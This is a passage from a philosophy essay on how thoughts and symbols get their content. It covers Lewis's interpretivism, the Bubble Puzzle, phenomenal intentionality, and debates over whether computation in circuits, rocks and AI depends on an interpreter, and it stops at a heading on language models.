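All this talk of interpreting Karl may suggest that someone has to do it, which would start the regress again.

Lewis's best interpretation is a standard that holds whether or not anyone applies it. There is a shortest walking route from Grand Central to the Museum of Modern Art even if nobody has worked it out, and someone who called a longer route the shortest would be wrong. In the same way, Karl had beliefs before Lewis thought of him, and an interpreter who misread him wouldn't change them. The mapmaker's decision about blue is different, because there was nothing for her to get wrong before she made it.

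Lewis, like Egan, compared contents to the numbers on a temperature scale. Elliott explains that on this view contents are labels for keeping track of a state's place in a network of causes and effects. The principles for assigning the labels belong to folk psychology, the largely unspoken theory by which people understand one another. Since people have this theory in their heads, Karl's content may seem to depend on their minds after all.

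On Lewis's view, the content of Karl's beliefs depends on interpreters only in a harmless way. People decided what the word "planet" would mean, but Jupiter was already a planet before they did. Similarly, folk psychology helps settle what we mean by "believes", and Karl's physical states and surroundings then settle what he believes. Unlike Egan's gloss, Lewis's principles don't vary with the purposes of whoever is giving the explanation. Even so, Lewis's view fits poorly with the idea that a state's content is internal to it.

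### Twisted interpretations

The more serious problem is that too many interpretations may fit. Pautz (2021) gives the example of Sally, an ancestor of ours who lived before language. Sally sees a ripe tomato and picks it. We would say that she believes there is a tomato in front of her and wants to eat it. But her action makes just as much sense if she believes there is a lump of mud in front of her and wants to eat mud.

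Sally's evidence seems to exclude the second interpretation, since she can see something red and round. But we could add that she has always regarded a red, round look as a sign of mud. As Lewis noted in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), one wrong content can compensate for another.

This can happen on a large scale. Suppose Karl posts some money to a famine charity. Consider two possible worlds that are exactly alike in everything Karl will ever perceive or do. In the first, the money buys food for people abroad. In the second, nothing exists beyond what Karl perceives, so there is nobody to feed. An ordinary interpretation says that, given that he posts the money, Karl thinks the first world has a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and that their values for him are 10 and −2. Posting the money is then worth

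0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8.

Now exchange the two probabilities and the two values. Karl is nearly sure that the world stops where his perceptions do, and what he wants most is to send money into nothing. Posting the money is worth

0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 10 = 8.8.

If keeping the money is worth 0 on both interpretations, he will post it on both. More evidence can't help, because the two worlds contain exactly the same evidence.

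Robbie Williams calls a problem of this kind the Bubble Puzzle. In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers explains that a person's perception and action concern only a limited bubble around her, so we can rearrange the contents of her thoughts about everything outside it. Putnam's permutations raise the same worry about words.

### Lewis's preference for natural properties

Lewis argued against Putnam that some things are more eligible for reference than others, regardless of what we stipulate. Here he applies that idea to thoughts as well as words.

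A property is more eligible if it is more natural, meaning it marks a real similarity among things. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne give the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would call much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Green is likewise more natural than grue. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. If an interpretation on which you mean green and one on which you mean grue fit you equally well, the first is better.

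Lewis didn't think unnatural properties were completely ineligible. He pointed out that he had just referred to one with the word "grue". Naturalness is a matter of degree, and other considerations, such as Goodman's explicit definition, can outweigh it.

The same idea applies to objects. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with a cat-shaped region of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Density and chemical composition change abruptly at Bruce's edge but not at the edge of the region, so Bruce is the better candidate for what we are talking about. This also helps with Quine's rabbit, since the animal has a sharp boundary while an undetached leg merges into the rest of it. Similarly, being a horse is a more natural property than being a horse or a cow at dusk. It is harder to see how we could use naturalness to decide whether a frog's signal means food or something small,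 dark and moving, because neither property looks especially natural.

Critics have concentrated on naturalness, but Elliott says Lewis regarded it as only one of several limits on what people can sensibly believe and want. Another limit is that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible, which rules out Sally's twisted desire. Limits on what people find plausible before they have any evidence also count against the interpretation on which Karl's world ends at the postbox. These limits mostly break ties between interpretations that already fit.

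They give the right answers, but we would like to know why they hold. Physics may have more use for electric charge than for charge-or-spoon, but that doesn't obviously show anything about what Sally is thinking about.

### Williams on responding to reasons

In his summary of *The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2021), Williams explains content in three stages. Perceptions get their content from their functions, much as Neander proposes. Beliefs and desires get theirs from whichever interpretation makes the thinker most rational, given her perceptions and actions. Public language gets its content from beliefs and desires, through conventions. Williams differs here from Lewis, who on Elliott's reading does not seek the interpretation that maximises rationality.

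Being rational in this sense includes responding well to reasons, as well as being consistent and choosing suitable means to one's ends. Suppose Sally has eaten many green tomatoes, found them all sour, and expects the next green one to be sour. If her concept picks out green things, she has made a sensible generalisation. On a twisted interpretation, it picks out a collection of unrelated things, and other parts of her belief are reinterpreted so that the whole belief is true in exactly the same circumstances as before. Williams argues in *Reply to Critics* (2021) that such an interpretation makes Sally worse at responding to her evidence. Twisted properties can't explain things, so they can't be part of a good explanation of what she has observed. We should therefore prefer natural contents because they make her a better reasoner.

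This improves on simply declaring that natural properties attract reference. But Williams acknowledges that his theory doesn't yet give a naturalistic account of content, because its basic ingredients include normative facts about when beliefs and actions are justified. Chalmers thinks that explaining rationality in non-normative terms would be a huge task, if it can be done at all.

Chalmers also doubts that this much rationality is part of having beliefs. We can easily imagine someone who has no morals, and almost as easily someone who always expects the future to be unlike the past. Someone who rejects the simplest deductions or never takes any means to her ends is much harder to imagine. If Chalmers is right, then even if most thinkers learn sensibly from experience, doing so may not be part of what gives their thoughts content.

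Chalmers suggests a simpler solution to the Bubble Puzzle. If Sally can perceive that two things are one metre apart, her thoughts can inherit the idea of a metre from her perceptions. She can then think about something 200 metres away by putting 200 such distances end to end, even if she can see only half that far. Williams replies that this assumes that a part of her perception already stands for the relation of being a metre apart. Suppose we exchange each thing for another, and say that two things stand in a twisted relation whenever their replacements are a metre apart. Some pair of things is a metre apart exactly when some pair stands in the twisted relation, so a state whose function is to respond to the first condition also has the function of responding to the second. The problem that Williams wanted rationality to solve for beliefs therefore also arises for perception. Chalmers's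 proposal may still work, but only with a better theory of how the parts of a perception get their content.

### Dickie's demon

The philosopher Imogen Dickie objects that Williams's explanation works only in worlds that fit the thinker's generalisations. In her example, Sally watches coloured balls fly past, notices that the red ones turn upwards, and concludes that all red balls do. In fact an invisible demon is hitting the balls with a tennis racket whenever it feels like it, and colour has nothing to do with where they go.

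Redness explains nothing in this world, and neither does a twisted substitute for it. So interpreting Sally as thinking about red things no longer seems to make her more rational. Yet when she follows one of the balls with her eyes and thinks "that one is turning", she is surely thinking about that ball. If the demon could interfere in the same way with everything else she thinks about, Williams could not explain this.

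Williams replies that Sally reasons well, because she draws the best conclusion from misleading evidence. An explanation can be good without being true if it is simple, predicts what she has seen, and uses properties of the right sort. "Red balls turn upwards" meets these conditions, but the twisted version doesn't.

The answer then depends on whether redness is still a property of the right sort in the demon's world. Williams considers two rules Sally might follow: prefer explanations in terms of natural properties, or prefer explanations in terms of properties that really do explain things in her own world. The rules favor the same explanations in ordinary worlds, but in the demon's world the first misleads her, and it may seem that only the second would give her justified beliefs. Williams answers with an idea adapted from Alvin Plantinga, that a method justifies beliefs if its purpose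 is to produce true ones and it does so reliably in normal circumstances. He counts a world as normal only if every property suited to explaining things actually explains something, so the demon's world is abnormal even for Sally, who has never lived anywhere else.

Williams's view of Sally's justification is the more plausible one, because it is hard to believe that she is unreasonable just because of a demon she can't detect. His definition of a normal world is less convincing, since the main reason to accept it seems to be that it gives the answer he needs. Dickie's own theory also explains what beliefs are about by how we justify them. In *Is Dickie's Account of Aboutness-Fixing Explanatory?*, Pepp discusses the worry that the theory is circular.

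### Where the evidence comes from

An interpreter who looks for reasonable beliefs has to know what evidence those beliefs should fit. Lewis doesn't treat this as a separate question because, as Elliott explains, he defined experiences together with beliefs and desires, identifying experiences partly by their causes and partly by the beliefs they produce. Williams relies on the functions of perceptual states to identify that evidence.

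Pautz thinks that Williams has left out the obvious source of Sally's evidence, which is her conscious experience. When she looks at the tomato, it seems to her that something reddish and round is there. Pautz argues that:

1. the content of this experience is inseparable from what the experience is like;
2. what the experience is like depends only on what is going on inside her; and
3. the experience therefore has a content that doesn't depend on her surroundings or her history.

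He suggests that experiences with this kind of content give Sally reasons, and that the best interpretation assigns her beliefs and desires that suit those reasons. This would explain why someone who seems to see a red thing tends to believe it is there, and why someone in terrible pain tends to want the pain to stop.

Williams rejects the argument. On his theory, a copy of Sally that formed by chance, like Swampman, would have perceptual states with no functions and so no content. He admits that it is hard to think of the copy's experience as lacking content. But he says it is also hard not to think that a red thing is supposed to cause the experience, which would be a mistake for a creature without functions. He regards the two temptations as the same error. This explains the intuition away only for people who already believe that content depends on functions, and supporters of phenomenal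 intentionality don't.

### Searle's argument from his own case

In 1987, John Searle replied to Quine from the first-person point of view, by asking what you yourself mean when you say "rabbit". His argument was roughly this:

1. If the facts about behaviour were all the facts there are, nothing would make it true that you meant rabbit and not undetached rabbit part.
2. You know from your own case that you meant rabbit.
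3. So the facts about behaviour are not all the facts there are.

He added that if the two meanings were no different from your point of view, you couldn't understand Quine's example, which requires you to consider them as alternatives.

This is a good argument against the view that meaning is nothing more than observable behaviour, but it doesn't establish which further facts determine meaning. A defender of causal or functional theories can agree that you know what you mean, and say that you know it because of the causes or functions of your thoughts.

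You may not know much about what you mean when you say "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbit", because a community whose word "rabbit" applied to undetached rabbit parts could say the same sentence and be just as right. Quine thought that we take our own language at face value and can go no further. Searle would answer that he can tell directly what he is thinking, without relying on a sentence. This answers Quine only if something in Searle's mind differs between thinking about rabbits and thinking about undetached rabbit parts.

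### Horgan and Graham's argument from determinacy

Terence Horgan and George Graham argue that our thoughts have determinate content, but that physical, functional and informational facts alone always leave rival contents open. They conclude that the phenomenal character of thinking, or what it is like to have a thought, determines which content the thought has.

Their argument works only if thinking has a character of its own, beyond the words and images that go with it. There is some evidence that it does. If you hear "visiting relatives can be boring" and take it to be about going to see your relatives, then suddenly take it to be about relatives who come to see you, your experience changes although the words don't. Similarly, Horgan and John Tienson say that thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking the corresponding thought about collections of undetached rabbit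 parts.

Part of that difference could come from the words, since the second thought takes a much longer sentence. A fairer test would use the same word for both. Suppose a philosophy student silently says "gavagai" while thinking of the whole animal, then says it again while thinking of its undetached parts. She may well notice a change, as she would with the relatives. So experience can probably distinguish these two contents, at least for an adult who has both ideas.

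However, the change in her experience might be an effect of the change in content rather than its cause. A critic can also ask why this particular feeling goes with whole rabbits and not with their parts. Horgan and Graham would say that this question misunderstands their view, because being about rabbits is part of what the experience is like. The experience doesn't need to be given a meaning, as a blue patch on a map does. Nothing else would then be needed to connect the thought to its content, but Horgan and Graham would still not have explained how the two are connected.

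Plus and quus are a harder test. While adding 2 and 3, you need not think about numbers above 56. You may feel that you could go on in the same way for any numbers. Someone who had learned quus might feel this too, since to her, answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be going on in the same way. Kripke considered the idea that meaning plus is a special experience, and objected that you couldn't work out from such an experience how to answer a new question. Horgan and Graham could insist that the two people's experiences must differ somehow. But the only reason to think so seems to be that their meanings differ, which is what experience was supposed to explain.

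In another of Putnam's examples, experience doesn't distinguish the contents at all. He imagines a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another substance, XYZ, rather than H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a woman on Earth and her twin on Twin Earth both think "Water is good to drink". (Human bodies contain water, so we have to ignore that difference between the twins.) Their experiences are the same, but most philosophers say the woman on Earth is thinking about H₂O and her twin about XYZ.

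Horgan and his colleagues accept this. They say that the twins share a narrow content, which depends only on what goes on inside them, and that their causal connections to different liquids give them different referents. The narrow content would be something like "the clear liquid that fills the rivers around here". Similarly, identical signs reading "You are here" indicate different places when they are in different stations. Lewis made a similar distinction. He imagined that Fred and Ted have each heard of a pretty town called Castlemaine, but that the towns are at opposite ends of the earth. Their inner states have the same content in one sense, but only Fred believes that the Castlemaine in Victoria is pretty.

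So even if experience supplies a kind of content, it doesn't fix reference without causes. But it might provide a way to select the right cause. If so, the explorer's experience could determine whether she was naming the tiger's species or only its striped surface.

### Thoughts that aren't conscious

A New Yorker who is asleep still believes that Broadway cuts across the grid. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality have to explain how a state that isn't conscious can have this content.

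According to Searle, an unconscious belief is a brain state that could produce the corresponding conscious thought. This works well for a sleeping woman's belief about Broadway, because she will have that thought if you wake her and ask. But many of the states that psychologists describe, such as the early stages of vision, can't become conscious. Searle concludes that they have no content, which means rejecting much of what cognitive scientists appear to claim.

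Horgan, Graham and Tienson say instead that an unconscious state gets its content from its place in a network that includes conscious states. The belief about Broadway would have its content partly because of the conscious judgements and decisions it leads to. Mendelovici appeals to what thinkers would take themselves to mean.

On Uriah Kriegel's account, an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter, in suitable conditions, would consciously take it to have that content. The interpreter needn't be the person whose state it is, so the account can cover early vision. It also avoids the regress, because the interpreter's conscious thoughts have their content in their own right.

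Lewis could leave the interpreter out of his theory and simply list the principles that make an interpretation correct, but Kriegel can't, because on his view all content ultimately comes from consciousness, and the interpreter supplies it. Yet he may not need her. If she would take a state to be about Broadway because of how it is connected to perception and action, it seems that those connections could fix its content without her. If she had no such reason, it is hard to see why her opinion should count, however conscious she was. Kriegel could reply that the connections leave several contents open and that her conscious thought selects one. But then an ideal interpreter with different habits of thought might select another.

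### Rational behaviour without consciousness

Suppose a system acts as sensibly as a person, but nobody knows whether it is conscious. The two approaches disagree about whether this uncertainty matters.

On Lewis's view, whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on whether it has inner states with the right causal roles. Sensible behaviour is evidence of such states, but not proof. Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that behaves like a person by looking up each response in an enormous table. Nothing inside Blockhead plays the causal role of a separate belief or desire, so Lewis and Williams can both say that it has none without appealing to its lack of consciousness.

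Williams originally required a separate inner state for each belief. Pautz objected with the case of a twin who has your experiences and behaves as you do, but whose brain is a network that we can't divide into such states. If you alternated between the two kinds of brain every hour, you wouldn't notice, yet Williams's requirement implies that your beliefs would keep disappearing, which Pautz finds incredible. Williams has now dropped the requirement. He says we should interpret each thinker in a way that suits its inner workings, so we might assign contents to sentences in one thinker and to something more like maps in another. He means this to cover octopuses, groups and future general AI as well as people.

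Williams still objects to lookup tables. He says that a creature with a lookup table inside and a full set of human experiences would still be as dumb as a toaster. If so, even a rich conscious life isn't enough for ordinary beliefs. His theory also doesn't say that a system has to be conscious to have them. It does require that the system's perceptual states have functions, and that there are facts about what it would be rational for it to believe. Williams admits that we don't have a theory of rationality for minds very different from our own.

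On Horgan and Graham's view, by contrast, the system has no original content if it isn't conscious, however well it behaves. It could have derived content, as a map does, if conscious people used its states to stand for things. On Kriegel's account, it could have derived content even if nobody used its states this way, because an ideal interpreter might take them to be about something. Pautz's combined view makes it harder to say what the system believes, since the reasons that are supposed to guide the interpretation come largely from experience.

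To find out whether the system has beliefs, a follower of Lewis would have to examine how its internal states cause one another, but a follower of Horgan and Graham could know all of that and still not know whether the system had any thoughts of its own.

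## Whether computation itself depends on an interpreter

A computer's designers can list its internal states and the rules that lead from one to the next, so it seems easy to find out how those states cause one another. But some philosophers think that a computer has no symbols and follows no rules until somebody interprets it. If they are right, people supply the symbols and rules as well as what the symbols mean.

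Suppose eight memory cells hold the pattern 01000001. Engineers decided that a high voltage in a cell counts as a 1. People also decided that the whole pattern stands for the number 65 in ordinary binary notation and the letter "A" in the usual code for text. They could have changed either decision without changing the other.

Almost everyone accepts that people decide what a program's states stand for. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) describes a chess program that could also control a strip of coloured lamps in an art installation. The program would go through the same steps in both cases, and only its use would settle whether a state stood for a rook or a lamp. The claim that the steps themselves depend on an interpreter is much more controversial.

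### Two operations in one gate

Bishop and Nasuto support the controversial claim with the example of a gate, a circuit with two inputs and one output. The output is at 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and at 0 volts otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If 5 volts is 1 | If 5 volts is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V and 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V and 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
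| 5 V and 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V and 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Some logic gates output 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts. If 5 volts stands for 1, such a gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 5 volts stands for 0, it computes OR, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 0. The circuit is the same in both cases, so nothing in it seems to make it an AND gate rather than an OR gate.

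However, these two descriptions are translations of each other. Anyone who knows one can get the other by swapping 0 and 1 throughout, just as they can convert a road's length from miles to kilometres. People chose the numerals, but the circuit itself determines that a high output requires two high inputs and that one low input is enough for a low output. Bishop and Nasuto also acknowledge that fewer rival readings fit as a circuit becomes more complex, though they think some choice always remains.

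Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* gives a better example, in which the two readings group the voltages differently. The gate has three levels: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (above 5). Two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low output, and any other pair gives a middle output.

| Inputs | Output | If only high is 1 | If middle and high are both 1 |
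|---|---|---|---|
| Low and low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| Low and middle | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Low and high | Middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Middle and middle | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Middle and high | Middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| High and high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The gate computes AND on one grouping and OR on the other, and swapping the numerals doesn't turn one reading into the other. Shagrir describes another gate that computes AND on both groupings. A chain of four gates that alternates the two kinds performs four ANDs on one grouping, and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. He thinks one could build very complex machines this way, though he has no general proof.

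As Shagrir concedes, the gate also has a single three-level description from which both readings follow. The claim that it computes AND and the claim that it computes OR can therefore both be true, and both would have been true if nobody had ever looked at it. The example shows that one device can carry out several computations at once, but not that any of them depends on an interpreter.

### Searle on meaning and on symbols

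When the philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 against the idea that computers understand things, he still took for granted that they manipulate symbols. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes listed as a response, and passes back answers that a Chinese speaker might have written, without understanding any of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program, as the man does, is not enough for understanding.

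Many people replied that the man's symbols lack meaning because he is shut in a room. They argued that if we put the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols for hamburgers would have causal links to hamburgers. Searle answered that they were already conceding that thinking involves more than manipulating symbols. He also denied that the robot would help, because if the man sat inside it, the camera would only send him more symbols, and he wouldn't know that some of the symbols he sent back were moving the robot's arms.

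Searle is right that causal and functional theories concede that a state's content depends on more than the program. But the man's ignorance is weak evidence against them. He acts as a mechanism inside the robot, and a cell in Joan's visual system doesn't know that its signals come from a horse either. If a state could have content only when some component that handled it understood it, we would again need a little man in the head to read the brain's map.

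Searle later made the stronger claim that a physical object doesn't have symbols in it unless someone treats it as having them. Shagrir reports Searle's 1992 example, in which the wall behind Searle implements WordStar, an early word-processing program. The wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements should match the program's steps.

### Putnam's rock

Putnam gave a more careful argument of this kind in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He claimed that every ordinary open system, meaning one affected by its surroundings, implements every finite automaton. An automaton is an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) sets out the proof and replies to it.

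Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Light and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same total physical state twice. Let s₁ be the range of states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the range in the second, and so on up to s₇. If A corresponds to being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and B to being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, then the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires. We could do the same for any other automaton by grouping the minutes differently.

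This resembles Newman's objection that any collection with enough members has any structure you like. Lewis might answer that "in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" isn't a natural way of grouping a rock's states. Chalmers doesn't rely on this answer, because he doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could rule out such groupings.

He objects instead that the rock only happened to go through the right sequence. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from a state corresponding to A to one corresponding to B even if its surroundings had been different. But if the sun had come out at 12:03, it might have gone into a state that we hadn't assigned to either. An automaton may also have rules that a particular run never uses. If one of these is that state C leads to state D, the rock must be one that would have gone into D if it had been in C. Putnam's construction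 doesn't even assign any states of the rock to C.

Chalmers then repairs the argument by adding a clock that ticks through new states whatever happens around it, and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. We assign the successive clock states to A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and to C, D and whatever follows when it is at 2. If someone had set the dial to 2, the system would have gone from C to D, as the rules require. Every object that contains a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

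He thinks this shows only that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. When an automaton's next state depends on its input, a clock that runs the same way whatever the input will usually fail to follow the automaton's rules. But a system can still follow them if it also keeps a record of every input it has received. Each history of inputs then puts the system in a different physical state, which we can map to the state the automaton would have reached. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number you enter, and another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. If we give the simple machine a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the automaton for the complicated one, though it never tests whether a number is prime.

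Chalmers therefore requires the parts of an automaton's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system, which must affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. A device that adds numbers column by column, for example, needs a part that holds the digit to carry. If we changed that part from 0 to 1 and left everything else alone, the total for the next column would have to rise by one. A rock has no part that works this way. Very few objects meet such conditions for a complicated computation, and whether an object meets them doesn't depend on anyone interpreting it.

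This supports the earlier suggestion that someone's method of adding could make it true that she means plus and not quus, though it still doesn't settle when a slip in the method counts as a fault.

Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a limited period every open system goes through the states of a given automaton as it runs a program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Bishop and Nasuto use Putnam's idea to argue that if the right computation were enough for consciousness, rocks would be conscious. It is hard to say whether consciousness could depend on what would have happened but didn't, but much easier to see why content might. If B would have occurred whether or not Joan was looking at a horse, B would be a poor candidate for a thought about horses. A rock that merely went through the same sequence of states as her brain would have no state that was sensitive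 to horses.

Shagrir accepts that rocks don't implement complicated automata. But his three-level gates meet Chalmers's conditions, so one machine could carry out two complicated computations at once. If each computation were enough for a mind, the machine would have two minds, which Chalmers accepts and Shagrir finds hard to believe. This is a problem for the view that computation alone is enough for a mind. If having a mind also depends on what the machine's states are connected to, there are more ways to choose between the two computations.

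### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, combines these worries in an argument about AI. He works at Google DeepMind but says that the views are his own. His conclusion is that no program could make a machine conscious. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A physical system carries out a computation only under a mapping from its physical states to abstract ones.
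2. Physical states are continuous, so someone has to divide them into a finite set of symbols.
3. The abstract states are concepts, which exist only in a subject who has formed them from experience.
4. Therefore, computation depends on a conscious "mapmaker".
5. Therefore, computation can't be what produces consciousness.

The second step concerns which physical states count as which symbols, and the third concerns what the symbols mean, so both bear on content. The fifth step concerns only consciousness, as does Lerchner's comparison with a computer simulation of photosynthesis, which produces no glucose. The lack of glucose does not show that the simulation fails to represent photosynthesis, since a printed map represents the Hudson without containing water.

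Lerchner accepts that a transistor tends to settle near particular voltages without anybody's help, which he calls discretization. In his view, a mapmaker is needed for "alphabetization", which means treating the many slightly different states near 5 volts as one symbol. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol. He infers that the course of the computation depends entirely on the mapmaker's rules.

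The claim that computation depends on an interpreter can't be right as it stands. If someone cut a wire in the chip, the computation would change even if the mapmaker's rules stayed the same. The circuit also does some of the grouping itself. If 4.9 and 5.0 volts have the same effect on every later gate, the machine responds to them in the same way whatever anyone calls them. Engineers built it to do this, but that doesn't mean it needs an interpreter afterwards.

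Lerchner also describes a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. With different keys, he says, the series could be a melody, the same melody backwards, a stream of share prices, or noise. The melody and the share prices differ in what the symbols stand for, so they don't show that we choose the symbols themselves. The backwards melody is more relevant, but the voltages restrict which keys will work. Suppose they are 1, 1 and 2 volts, and one key turns them into the notes C, C, G. No key that gives each voltage a single note can turn them into G, C, C, because the first two notes must be the same. If every voltage were different, we could choose any notes we liked, as Putnam did with the states of his rock. But then we would be matching a single sequence and ignoring how the device would have behaved in other circumstances.

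In his third step, Lerchner considers a program that sorts data into clusters without labels. It may find a cluster that matches red things, but he says this isn't a concept of red unless experiences of red lie behind it. Someone who thinks that all original content comes from consciousness will agree, but functional theorists won't, and he gives them little reason to change their minds. He also doesn't need this step to show that people assign meanings to the symbols in an ordinary computer, which hardly anyone denies.

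### Sensors and motors

Lerchner rejects the robot reply too. A robot's sensor turns heat into a voltage, and a converter that people calibrated turns the voltage into a number. The program works only on these numbers, and motors turn its results into movement. He compares the robot to a weather model, which doesn't become the weather by receiving live measurements. He uses the term "transduction fallacy" for the belief that connecting a program to the world in this way could make it conscious.

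Lerchner grants, however, that sensors and motors solve part of the symbol grounding problem. If each symbol got its meaning only from other symbols, a machine would be like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. He agrees that a robot can avoid this regress by connecting its symbols to things in the world. He denies only that this connection would give the robot an experience of what the symbols mean.

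This concession is important. A weather model's numbers can be about the weather even though the model isn't the weather, and a theory of reference has to explain only how they can be about it. On Lerchner's view, a robot might therefore refer to things without being conscious, if mapping symbols to the world in the right way is enough for reference. Searle denied that the camera would help even this much. The difficulties from earlier sections remain, since a robot's symbol for heat would also correlate with the voltage in its sensor.

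### Computation as a feature of mechanisms

Several philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski, hold that certain mechanisms compute, and that we discover this as we discover that a heart pumps. On Piccinini's account, as Lerchner summarises it, a computing mechanism manipulates "digits", physical states that the mechanism's own organisation distinguishes from one another. Digits don't have to stand for anything, so the memory cells can have definite digits in them before anyone decides whether the pattern is a number or a letter.

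Piccinini also thinks we can settle what a mechanism computes by looking at its task and what it is connected to, such as a keyboard and screen or an animal's senses and muscles. Suppose Shagrir's gate moves a robot's arm whenever the gate's output is above 2.5 volts. The middle and high outputs then have the same effect, which favours reading the gate as computing OR. Shagrir answers that the arm could instead move a little for a middle output and a lot for a high one. We could then count either any movement or only a large movement as 1, so both readings would be available again.

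This could happen, but the arm's function may rule out one reading. If a small movement is enough to close the gripper on a cup, and the robot learned the movement because of that effect, then the difference that matters for this task is between no movement and some movement. Miłkowski similarly appeals to natural selection to explain how an evolved mechanism could have a computational function without an engineer.

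Bishop and Nasuto agree that evolution narrows down the possible descriptions. But they say that selection favours a physical mechanism because of what it does for the animal, which doesn't settle how to divide its activity into states, what to count as input and output, or where the mechanism ends. A scientist makes these choices, and could make different ones for the same mechanism with the same function. Bishop and Nasuto say the same about David Kaplan and Carl Craver's rule that a good computational model must match the parts and causes of the real mechanism. They think the rule tells us how to describe the mechanism well, but that the description is still distinct from the mechanism itself.

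They are right that scientists choose how to describe a mechanism and that selection may leave several choices open. But their main example of incompatible descriptions is a gate that can be described as computing either AND or OR, and those descriptions are compatible once we say which voltage counts as 1 in each. Where a mechanism's boundary is unclear, we might just say the boundary is vague.

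Bishop and Nasuto quote a related reply from the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." The voltages in a machine affect one another whether or not anybody labels them. Bishop and Nasuto accept this about each particular machine. But they argue that saying two machines have the same organisation puts them in one category, and that someone has to decide what belongs in it.

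This argument would also count against Bishop and Nasuto's own view. They believe that consciousness depends on metabolism, through which a living thing keeps producing and repairing its own parts. But metabolism is a category too, and it covers the activity of countless different cells. They answer that a conscious system must be the relevant physical process and not a description of it. But two different events can both really be storms. If different cells can share a kind of metabolism without a mapmaker, different machines should be able to share a kind of causal organisation without one.

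Bishop and Nasuto also discuss the philosopher Ron Chrisley's point that computation might be part of what makes a system conscious without being enough by itself. Similarly, a McLaren may be an essential part of how a particular Grand Prix was won, even though winning also takes a good driver and a good team. They reply that physical processes do all the causing and that "computation" is just a label for some of those processes. Chrisley's point also applies to content, and there their reply does little to weaken it. On Shea's theory, for example, a state has content partly because of its role in a process that leads to success, whether or not we call that process a computation.

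### Whether neural codes would be stipulated too

Neuroscientists also have to decide how to divide up their measurements. A researcher recording from the toad's T5(2) cells might write 1 for rapid firing and 0 for one or two spikes, or the other way round. She might set the boundary at five spikes or at ten. If choices like these made the symbols in a computer depend on an interpreter, the toad's code would also depend on the researcher.

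Lerchner accepts that treating a nerve cell's spike as a symbol requires a mapmaker, just as treating a voltage as a symbol does. But he thinks that concepts are physical states of a living subject and that thinking isn't computation, so he doesn't conclude that our thoughts get their meaning from neuroscientists. In his account, the subject's metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states, without the subject choosing how to divide it up.

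If a body can divide up continuous physical states without anyone deciding on the divisions, then doing so doesn't require an earlier act of interpretation, and we need a reason why a circuit couldn't do it too. Lerchner could say that a circuit only settles into stable states, whereas a living subject experiences something. But then the difference comes from experience, and the point about continuous voltages adds nothing to the argument.

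A better account of the toad starts with what its brain does with the spikes. Rapid firing leads the toad to turn and one or two spikes do not, whichever numeral the researcher writes down. If the timing of the spikes also varied, but the cells that received them responded only to their number, timing would not be part of the code for those cells. If other cells responded to the timing, one burst of firing could carry two codes at once, like Shagrir's gate with a different device connected to each reading. Researchers can discover such facts by experiment and can be wrong about them.

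This gives us vehicles that don't depend on an interpreter, but it doesn't yet give us their content. Bishop and Nasuto think that meaning comes from the needs of a whole organism. In support, they describe a robot that Nasuto and his colleagues controlled with living rat neurons grown on a plate of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands, but Bishop and Nasuto report no sign that the system understood anything. They think this is because it had no body whose survival was at stake. The experiment suggests that living tissue isn't enough, but it can't show that a body was what was missing, because the culture also lacked a rat's normal brain structure and history of learning.

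An organism's needs could still provide a standard of success, as selection and learning do on functional theories. A toad that snaps at a black stripe goes hungry, and this matters to the toad whatever anyone thinks. But its hunger doesn't settle whether Millikan or Neander is right about what the cell represents.

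## Whether the words of language models refer

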